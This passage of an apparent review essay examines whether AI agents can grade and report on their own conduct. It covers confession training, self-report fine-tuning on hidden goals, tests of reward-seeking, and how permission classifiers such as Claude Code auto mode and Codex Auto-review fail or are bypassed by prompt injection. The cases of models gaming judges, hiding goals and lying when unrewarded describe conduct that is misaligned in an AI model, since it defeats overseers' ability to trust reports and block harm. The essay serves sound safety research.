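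The argument depends on admissions being easier to check than answers, since the judge only has to check what the model points out. For the same reason, Barak and colleagues expect flagrant cheating to be the easiest kind to confess.

One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and it learned to trick the judge by adding false word counts. One letter opened with a sentence of 11 words marked "(12)". As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the word limits. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose and eventually approached 100%. In its confession for that letter, the model wrote that it had not kept to the word counts.

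This result is encouraging because the reports improved even as one influence pushed the answers towards deception. But no comparison run used the same training without the reward for confessing, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement the reward caused.

Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after training, using several kinds of misconduct that the training hadn't targeted. When the model had misbehaved, it was clearly more likely after training to say that the misbehaviour had made it fail an objective, whereas before training it had more often said it was unsure. This change seems to reflect more careful checking at least as much as less lying. When the model hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference, and its reports had mostly been correct from the start.

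### Shared weights as an advantage

Barak and colleagues consider it an advantage that a self-grader runs on the same weights as the agent, although this is the basis of the circularity objection. A model that confesses in the same conversation can draw on the activations from its earlier work, including reasoning it never wrote down, while an outside grader has access only to the text.

Both views could be right. The agent that sent the bank file may have information about why it did so that other graders lack, and still tend to excuse itself. Rewarding honesty might train it out of that tendency. Barak and colleagues want to find out whether models confess more accurately about their own conversations than about another model's, which would show whether the extra information helps.

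When the reporter and the agent share weights, teaching the model to confess could also change how it behaves the rest of the time. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by storing an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the adapter can't alter the agent's actions. The reporter still depends on the agent's own weights, though, because the adapter runs on top of them.

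### Faults that go unconfessed

A model can't confess to a violation it hasn't detected. Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. If the supplier-email agent mistook a lookalike address for the accountants' real one, it would honestly report that it had followed the rule.

Confessions also have a fixed format, so a model might answer every question truthfully and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues think reading a model's reasoning is more likely to reveal such problems.

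Deliberate concealment is a harder problem, because the path-of-least-resistance argument assumes that the judge has a fair chance of catching a lie. A false report that all is well makes no specific claim to check, so the judge can refute it only by finding the fault, which may be as hard as checking the original work. Suppose a model has tampered with its results so subtly that the judge would notice only once in 1,000 times. If the model reports no faults, the judge accepts the report 99.9% of the time. If it explains the tampering, the judge accepts the report only 95% of the time, because there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands the explanation and marks it as inaccurate. The reward therefore favours concealment. The model could even confess to a few trivial faults to look thorough.

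A developer can shift these odds by giving the judge more computing time than the model, or by penalising a discovered omission much more heavily than an unclear explanation. Developers can also plant opportunities to cheat, so that the judge can recognise when a report leaves out a cheat. This still relies on the model reporting cheats that nobody planted just as reliably. Confession training is therefore less likely to work as misconduct becomes subtler and models become better at predicting the judge.

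Instructions in the context can also override honest confession. A small replication trained Qwen3-8B on the word-count task, scoring its confessions with a program that counted the words. Honesty improved with training and held up when the system prompt said that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against the model. When the system prompt told the model always to claim full compliance, it honestly confessed only about 3% of its failures, and training didn't help. Each version of the model produced just 64 test answers, but the difference is far too large to be chance. An attacker who can plant text that the model obeys may be able to control both its action and its confession.

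The replication also supports the point about confusion, because most of the false confessions disappeared when the prompt made models number every word before confessing. The false confessions apparently came more from models not checking for failures than from hiding them.

### Fine-tuning on admitted errors

Besides reinforcement learning, a model can learn to report on itself through self-report fine-tuning, in which it copies examples of honest admissions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gave a false answer in half of them, but always replied honestly when the user asked whether its answer was true.

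They then gave the model hidden goals unrelated to those questions. In one task it had to organise a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The system prompt told it to keep the goal secret. Afterwards the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it, while the fine-tuned model almost always admitted it. The fine-tuned model wrongly confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no such goal, and its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Across four tasks, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details when questioned further, while the original revealed none.

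Fine-tuning changed only what the model said about its hidden goals, which it pursued as successfully as before. The model also admitted to goals it had failed to achieve, so an admission showed what it had been told to do rather than what it had done. Asking whether its behaviour was harmful worked less well than asking directly about hidden objectives, partly because some goals, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't clearly harmful.

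Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow its system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it, which is a concern for a firm. The original model followed the system prompt in 72% of these conflicts and the fine-tuned model in 61%. The fine-tuned model may therefore be more honest partly because it is less likely to obey the order to keep a secret, although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. The supplier-email agent's rule on financial files is also in its system prompt, so the same training could make the agent more likely to break the rule, as well as more honest about breaking it.

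The training also taught the model to give false answers. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the original training method on factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right, and the fine-tuned model got 43% of them wrong. They tried to fix this by replacing the supplied falsehoods with GPT-4.1's own mistakes. The error rate fell to 11%, close to the 9% for the model without fine-tuning, but the change also removed most of the improvement in honesty. When a system prompt told the models to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, a model trained on supplied falsehoods said it had made a mistake 48 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than without training.

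It isn't clear why. A model may need practice at admitting things it knows to be false, which its sincere mistakes don't provide. Some of the earlier results fit this idea. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on questions it consistently got wrong, and found that training it to admit what it believed to be false carried over to hidden goals much better than training it to admit what was actually false. Yet Chaurasia and colleagues found that the model's confidence in its mistakes made almost no difference. All of these experiments used GPT-4.1, and the hidden goals came from the prompt. A model might find it harder to describe a goal it acquired in training.

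Other training for honesty is less specialised. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared several methods on models that lie. The best were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving people. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* teaches agents to give a visible signal while they are misbehaving, and the behaviour carried over to situations where nobody had told them to misbehave.

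### What the model believes the grader wants

Rewarding a model for honesty may teach it to be honest, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two are hard to distinguish because they produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

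The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a task that it couldn't complete without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The researchers did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

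| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, in which the late version also showed a larger gap than the early one. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it, so these rates don't describe how the released model behaves.

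The 9% figure is partly encouraging for confession training, because it suggests that a model strongly drawn to reward can be very honest when it believes honesty will be rewarded. But training the model against false reports might only change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could score well on every alignment test and behave differently where it expects no grading. For example, the supplier-email agent might confess reliably in the firm's tests and stop when it concluded that nobody was scoring its confessions.

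## From a raised flag to a blocked action

An agent that reliably reports its own violations doesn't protect the firm unless something stops the action. The supplier-email agent could write that its email breaks the rule on financial files, and the software could log that comment and send the email anyway. Detection means flagging an unsafe action, and enforcement means blocking it once it's flagged. The attack success rate depends on both, so a firm that looks only at that rate can't tell whether the grader missed the attacks or the software didn't act on its flags.

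### Critiques as advice

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described an influential critique loop for agents:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator, which may be a model, a simple rule or a set of tests, decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If it failed, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
4. The software stores the reflection, resets the environment and lets the agent try again with the reflection in its context.

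In one example from a text-based household game, the agent fails to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It writes that it should have found the lamp first, and succeeds on the next attempt. Criticism can safely come after the action here because the game resets between attempts, but a sent email can't be undone this way. The loop also has no step that halts the agent when an action is dangerous. Shinn and colleagues built it to improve performance, and suggest only in passing that someone could monitor the reflections before the agent uses a tool.

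A model's choice of action doesn't reliably follow its own judgment either. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 60 scenarios in which a tool call would work but would break a stated policy. They asked each model whether the call should be blocked, and separately measured which action it ranked first. In 16 scenarios, Qwen3 correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still ranked it first. Mistral Small did this in 35 scenarios and Gemma 3 in all 60. The models didn't carry out any of the actions.

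The researchers then changed the models' activations to push the verdict strongly towards "block". This affected the preferred action only 1% to 4% as much as a change aimed at the action itself. But a "block" verdict added to the context as text from outside shifted the preference strongly. Showing the agent a grader's verdict can therefore help, though the agent can still go ahead with the action.

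The same gap appears in agents that do act. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 263 risky skills (packages of instructions and code that users download from public marketplaces). Even the safest combination of model and agent software took unsafe actions in about 17% of cases. In one recurring pattern, the agent warned the user about the risk but went ahead anyway, or warned them only after the damage was done.

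### Making the flag halt the agent

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, measured the effect of enforcement by changing only whether the software stops the run at any safety flag or logs the flag and continues. In each run, a model plans a task, criticises its own plan and revises it. An attacker adds a harmful step to the plan and puts it back after every revision. Two other models then judge whether the final plan achieves the attacker's goal, and a run stopped by a flag counts as a failed attack.

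Across about 200 pooled runs per condition, including some on open models, blocking cut attack success from 48.3% to 10.8%. The table shows results for five closed models on a set of 50 tasks, a set of 200, and tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. Each cell gives the attack success rate without blocking, then with it.

| Model | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | AgentDojo tasks |
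|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% → 2.0% | 60.6% → 1.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.7% → 0.0% | 43.7% → 0.4% | 43.7% → 2.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 41.4% → 0.0% | 62.2% → 31.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% → 0.0% | 48.1% → 0.1% | 50.7% → 2.5% |
| Grok-4 | 26.4% → 0.9% | 83.0% → 0.6% | 76.8% → 47.3% |

This is strong evidence against the third premise of the circularity objection, at least for this kind of attack. The same model wrote the plan and criticised it with the attacker's step in view, and its flags were usually good enough to stop the attack once the software acted on them.

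The attack was unusually powerful, though. The attacker restored the harmful step after every revision, so a critique could not work in the ordinary way, by getting the model to drop the step. The experiment probably makes advice look less useful than it is. The attacker could also write directly into the agent's plan, whereas someone who emails the supplier-email agent can only plant text in what it reads. When Wang tested attacks of that kind on the 50 tasks, they succeeded 1.8% of the time with blocking off and 0.9% with it on, so those agents had little need of enforcement.

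Independent evidence from ordinary programming suggests that binding checks do more than advice. *EviACT* (2026) ran the same automatic checks on an agent that repairs software bugs. The agent fixed 72.7% of 300 bugs when the results were only added to its context, and 81.0% when a failed check stopped it from moving on. These checks included compiling and testing the code, so their results were more reliable than a model's self-assessment.

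### Gates in current agent software

Wang reports that none of five agent frameworks halts by default when a critic raises a safety flag. That finding is partly out of date because it relies on old versions of AutoGen and LangChain. The attacks also ran on imitations of those two frameworks. In the imitations, blocking reduced attack success from 74% to 24% and from 83% to 31%, so many attacks still succeeded.

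*Tether* (2026) notes that many production agents now have a second model review commands before they run. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can block an action based on a classifier's verdict. Khan (2026) tested six current frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* and found that five have an approval gate, which pauses the agent until a person decides.

In all five frameworks, if the model had requested another action in the same step, the software could carry out that action while the first one waited for approval. Rejecting the first action afterwards couldn't undo the second. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the five, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval gate ran during the pause. Actions that depended on the decision always waited for it.

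How often this matters depends on how often models request such combinations. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs on tasks Khan had written to make them possible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. On a more natural benchmark, models made their changes one at a time, so the leak didn't occur unless a prompt injection caused it. Khan's fix sends every action through a separate program outside the framework, and this program blocked every violation in the tests. A firm that relies on an approval gate should check that the system can't send anything else out while an email is waiting for approval.

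### Unreadable verdicts, false alarms and weak auditors

Blocking did little to protect Grok-4 on the AgentDojo tasks, where 47.3% of attacks still succeeded. The software found no flag to act on in 87% of those runs, compared with 34% on the 50 tasks. Wang blames hedged critiques that the software couldn't interpret, and gives the same explanation for Grok-4.3's 31.7%. But the log would look the same if the model had judged the plan safe, so some of these failures may be attacks the model missed.

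Wang trained a small Qwen model to read ambiguous critiques and decide whether to halt the task. On these critiques, attack success was 15.0% with a keyword list, 2.6% with the untrained Qwen model and 0.7% with the trained one. The critiques were synthetic because the main experiment hadn't stored the real text. On one type of critique, the trained model also halted every harmless task.

That system treats any output it can't read as permission to continue, which is the wrong default for a safety check. A firm could require an explicit "allow" in a fixed format and hold the email if the model outputs anything else. Vague critiques would then cause delays, which someone would notice, instead of letting attacks through unnoticed.

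Enforcement also makes false alarms more harmful, since a mistaken flag now stops legitimate work. On harmless tasks, the five closed models wrongly halted 4 of 250 runs, or 1.6%. In all four, the critic treated cautious wording in the plan, such as a step to check the user's permission, as a warning sign. If attacks are rare enough, even that false alarm rate would halt more legitimate actions than attacks.

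A binding flag also depends on the model's ability to spot the harmful step. Wang had ten open models audit plans containing a harmful step, worded in many different ways, and sorted the wordings by how strongly they registered in each model's activations. On the wordings that registered least, Gemma 3 12B let through 16% of the harmful steps, while R1-Llama-70B, the largest of the ten models, let through 99%. Size was therefore a poor guide to how well a model audited.

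The paper describes a hundredfold spread between auditors, but this holds only for the wordings that registered most, where R1-Qwen-32B let through 1% and R1-Llama-70B let through 98%. On the other wordings, the worst auditor let through six or seven times as many as the best. Even that gap makes the choice of auditor decisive, because nothing is halted unless the auditor raises a flag.

### Testing the formula

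Wang separates detection from enforcement with a formula. Let p_d be the chance that the auditor flags an attack, and p_e the chance that a flag halts the agent. Then:

attack success ≥ 1 − p_d · p_e

If flags never halt the agent, p_e is 0 and the floor is 100%, so improving the auditor doesn't lower it. If flags always halt the agent, p_e is 1 and the floor is 1 − p_d. Wang estimates p_d at 0.71, so the floor in this case is 29%.

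The measurements contradict this. With blocking on, attack success was 10.8%, far below the predicted minimum. The paper nevertheless counts the result as a confirmation because 10.8% is less than 29%. With blocking off, attack success should have been close to 100%, but it was 48.3%. Wang suggests that models occasionally stopped on their own, so p_e was small but not zero. That can't explain the difference, because the formula allows a rate of 48.3% only if p_e is at least 0.73.

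The error is an assumption that every unblocked attack succeeds. Many attacks fail without any blocking, for example because the model leaves the harmful step out of its final plan. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds when nothing blocks it. A corrected formula, which is not in Wang's paper, is:

attack success = s(1 − p_d · p_e)

With blocking off, this gives s, which the experiment measured at 48.3%. With blocking on, it gives 0.483 × 0.29, or about 14%, just inside the 95% interval of 7% to 15% that Wang reports around the 10.8%.

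The calculation assumes that the auditor is equally likely to flag attacks that would have succeeded and attacks that would have failed anyway. It also assumes that the estimate of 0.71 applies to the pooled set, that the runs with blocking on and off were otherwise alike, and that the auditor gets one chance to raise a flag. The last assumption is doubtful because the loop can run for several rounds. With three independent chances, attack success would be 0.483 × 0.29³, or about 1.2%. That is close to the results for the closed models on the 50 tasks but much too low for the pooled set. An auditor that misses a harmful step once may well miss it again, so extra rounds may add little.

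Wang's practical conclusion still holds after the correction. Suppose the firm improves its auditor so that p_d rises from 0.71 to 0.95. Attack success stays at 48.3% if the software ignores flags, but falls from about 14% to 2.4% if every flag halts the agent.

### Self-audit and audit by another company's model

With blocking on, Wang found that 4.5% of attacks succeeded when models audited their own plans and 10.3% succeeded when another company's model audited them. Wang's explanation for why the outside auditor didn't help is that companies train their models for safety in similar ways, so the models share blind spots.

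The overall figures combine three models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 audited each other's plans, and GPT-5.5 audited Claude Haiku's. Arranging the results by auditor suggests a simpler explanation:

| Auditor | Whose plan | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Its own | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Its own | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own | 14.8% |
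| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 33.3% |

Claude Opus was the auditor in every successful attack. When GPT-5.5, another company's model, audited Opus's plans instead, attack success fell from 14.8% to zero. Cross-auditing looks worse overall because it also made Opus the auditor of GPT-5.5's plans, in which GPT-5.5 had caught every attack itself. Opus's weakness as an auditor can therefore explain both the improvement on its own plans and the worse overall result.

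Shared blind spots don't explain these results well. If they were the cause, GPT-5.5 should have missed some of what Opus missed, and self-audit should have been the weakest arrangement, because a model shares all its blind spots with itself. The results don't show why Opus did poorly. It may have overlooked the harmful steps or written verdicts that the software couldn't read.

The samples are also small. The percentages and the total of 338 runs, which includes two other defences, are consistent with 4 successful attacks in 88 self-audit runs and 9 in 87 cross-audit runs. Chance could easily produce that difference. It is also unclear from the description of the pairings whether Haiku audited some of GPT-5.5's plans. If it did, the last row of the table combines results from different pairings.

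Models from different companies do share errors in other settings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A firm therefore shouldn't treat a second model as fully independent, but Wang's comparison gives it no good reason to prefer self-audit. It should test its chosen auditor on the agent that auditor will check.

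The most effective defence in the comparison combined self-audit with a program that halts the agent if its plan differs too much from a clean version. It let through 1.1% of attacks, but none of the defences worked well against an attacker who adapted to them.

### The reference monitor

Computer security had a standard for enforcement long before language models. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and worried that a legitimate user might write a program to take control of it. In response, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements, and self-review by the agent does poorly on two of them:

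| Requirement | Anderson's reason | Self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Any program that escapes the check becomes part of what people must trust | Passes if outside software demands a verdict before every action and waits for it |
| Tamper-proof | A mechanism that someone can alter offers no security | Fails, because steering can alter the verdict |
| Small enough to analyse and test completely | Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case | Fails, because nobody can test a large model on every possible context |

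Wang judges that Reflexion's controller meets none of the requirements, one of which is that the check is always invoked. Making a flag halt the action brings a system much closer to meeting that requirement, because the software can then refuse to act without a verdict. The system still fails it if the model chooses when to criticise itself, if a tool runs on someone else's servers before the check, or if a second action goes through during a pause.

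A developer can protect the code that halts the agent from tampering, but that code depends on the model's verdict. Altering the model's weights or activations is tampering in Anderson's sense. Planted text is less clear-cut, because it leaves the model unchanged and only gives it a misleading input. But such text can change how the model judges as well as what it judges.

Anderson wanted a security mechanism small enough to analyse and test completely, and rejected one operating system of the time partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for that. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them how it will judge a given email. A firm can estimate the model's catch rate on a sample of cases, which is useful but much weaker than complete analysis and testing.

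Ordinary code can meet all three requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a program that sits between a model and its tools and checks each call against fixed rules. ARM runs as a separate process, so the agent can't change the rules, and developers can test each layer of rules separately. Another system, *Agenra* (2026), has a core with machine-checked proofs.

*Agenra* acknowledges that such a monitor can't enforce a requirement missing from its policy, and that if an attacker has corrupted the company directory, the monitor will apply its rules correctly but use the wrong address. *Kairos* (2026) adds that whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody could specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block will sometimes refuse legitimate work or let an attack through.

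For the supplier-email agent, a few lines of code could hold every attachment addressed to someone outside an approved list, regardless of how the agent had been steered. Catching account numbers pasted into the text of an email would still require a grader that can interpret the text, and steering could influence that grader's verdict.

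## Separating the grader from the agent

Steering can change a verdict only if it reaches the grader, so a developer can protect the verdict by making the grader share less with the agent. Graders range from the least independent, the agent grading itself in the next turn of the same conversation, to the most independent, a few lines of code that apply a fixed rule. The table shows which kinds of steering each way of separating the grader from the agent removes on its own.

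| Separation | Planted text | Hostile persona in the instructions | Altered activations | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later turn of the same conversation | No | No | No | No |
| Fresh context | Yes, if the grader doesn't read that text | Yes, if the grader has its own system prompt | No, if the operator steers every copy | No |
| Agent's reasoning hidden from the grader | Only the excuses it led to | Only the excuses it led to | Only the excuses it led to | Only the excuses it led to |
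| Different weights | No | No | Yes, unless someone also steers the grader | Yes, unless someone also altered the grader |
| Different developer | No | No | Yes, and an attacker would need access to a second company's systems | Yes, and an attacker would need access to a second company's systems |
| Rule in ordinary code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer usually has to combine several of these. If the firm sends the supplier-email agent's whole conversation to another company's model, the new grader has unaltered weights but reads the planted email. A fresh copy of the agent's own model can avoid the planted email, but it keeps any fault in the weights.

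A fresh context also avoids most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured in later turns. Hiding the agent's reasoning keeps the grader from reading invented excuses like those Yong and Bach found.

### What the auto mode classifier reads

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model called the classifier decides instead.

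The classifier doesn't check when the agent reads or searches files. It also doesn't check edits inside the project directory, because the user can review those later. It does check shell commands, web requests and most other actions. It first answers in one token whether to block the action, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the answer is yes, it reasons about the action and decides again.

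At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it had different weights from the agent only if the user had chosen another model for the agent. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* listed Sonnet 5 as the default by November 2026. If that model is unavailable, the classifier may run on the same model as the agent.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results, because planted text usually arrives in them. If the supplier-email agent used this design, the classifier would read an employee's request for a summary, followed by a call that sends bank details to a stranger. It could block the call without reading the planted email.

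Removing the tool results hides where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Removing the prose hides the agent's reasoning, which might describe a harmful plan even when each action looks harmless. Catching that would take a separate monitor that reads the reasoning.

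When Anthropic added the prose and tool results back, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent exceeds what the user authorised while trying to help. Given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The design therefore relies heavily on the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. This is mostly what users want, but if someone pastes a supplier's email into the chat, auto mode may treat the email's contents as the user's request.

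When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives the instruction as a user message, so the task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the agent delegates it. By November the classifier was also reading CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project, so a hostile persona written into that file would reach both the agent and the classifier.

### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

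Anthropic published these results for the classifier in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | First answer alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Unsafe actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Unsafe actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step reviews only actions that the first answer would block. It can clear a false alarm, but it can't catch anything the first answer missed, so it can't lower the miss rate and may raise it.

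The 17% figure is about nine of 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it may lack the subtlest cases, which nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Making the classifier more independent of the agent wouldn't correct this error, because it would still have to work out what the user meant. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

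By November, the consent rules required a user to name the branch that the agent could overwrite. Saying "you can force-push" was not enough, and an approval that did name the branch normally covered only one overwrite.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so a false alarm usually only means a retry. The user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A steered agent could use its retries to attempt the same harm differently. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real chance is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one version will tend to block similar ones.

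### Anthropic's tests from August 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports several tests, all of which the company ran or commissioned.

The largest test compared auto mode with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and those who had already answered at least 50 requests rejected about 5%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

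The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this test. A classifier may also notice a dangerous command more easily when nothing in the session led up to it than when an agent arrived at it gradually.

The testers were also less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed. They rejected 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5.2%). If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 of those 116. Adding a tester's judgement to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

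Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this as a pilot for developing ways to test such monitors. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it on both the shared attacks and others it had withheld. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those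 the old one had caught.

The main improvement was to give the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Claude Code's software checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier. This restores some of the context the classifier loses by not seeing tool results, without showing it text that an attacker could have written.

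The prompt-injection test is much less informative about the classifier. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But when the researchers switched off the permission checks, the average success rate was only 0.09%. If each of the three Claude models faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. The models resisted almost every attack without the classifier, so there were almost no attacks left for the classifier to stop.

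Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an injection that got past auto mode in 80% of attempts, by Rehberger's account.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it had too little information about the surroundings. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested those conditions in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a numbered ticket, and someone else has a job with nearly the same name. Each request had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change.

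The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

More than a third of the actions were file edits that auto mode allows without review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed the data instead. Anthropic had assumed users could review such edits later, but later review is little help when an edit takes effect immediately. In November the classifier still didn't review most edits inside the working directory.

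Of the actions that reached it, the classifier flagged 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so over the whole set its verdicts were nearly worthless as evidence of whether an action was safe. The strong form of the circularity objection predicts this result for a steered model, but this classifier was unsteered, and a grader can fail just as badly because it lacks information.

The design of auto mode makes that explanation plausible. The classifier needed tool results to identify who owned a job, but the software had removed them. Ji and colleagues also think the classifier relied on a rough rule that large batches are risky, so it tended to miss precise but unauthorised deletions. Restoring the tool results might not be enough, because the agent had them and still attempted 142 unsafe actions.

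The verdicts were worse on some tasks than on others. The classifier blocked 15 of 32 unsafe attempts to cancel jobs and 6 of 57 safe ones. It blocked only 1 of 4 unsafe attempts to restart services but 13 of 40 safe ones.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested one model on simulated systems in April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Another Claude model decided which actions were unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. The test is a good measure of how auto mode handled unclear permissions at that time, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users come to harm.

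Ordinary code can enforce some limits that the classifier can't be relied on to enforce. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any changes, the classifier will treat that as a reason to block publishing. But it relies on rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear if the software drops that message when compressing the conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software applies in every mode. Deny rules still have gaps because they match a command as written. In an optional setting called Code Mode, the agent can run commands in forms that the rules don't match.

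### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access by default. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside those limits. In Auto-review mode, a separate Codex agent, rather than the user, answers the request.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) justifies separating the two agents because they have different jobs. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which gives it a reason to treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. OpenAI can also test and improve the reviewer separately.

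Auto-review hides less from the grader than auto mode does. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the corresponding page for Codex.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Included | Included |
| Agent's visible prose | Removed | Included |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Removed | Removed |
| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones included |
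| Extra facts | The software supplies a few | The reviewer can look things up, but rarely does |
| Actions that skip review | Reading files and most edits in the working directory | Anything the sandbox already allows |

OpenAI's reviewer could find out who owns a job or an email address, but planted text can reach it through the tool results, and the agent's visible prose could persuade it. Removing only the hidden reasoning doesn't prevent either.

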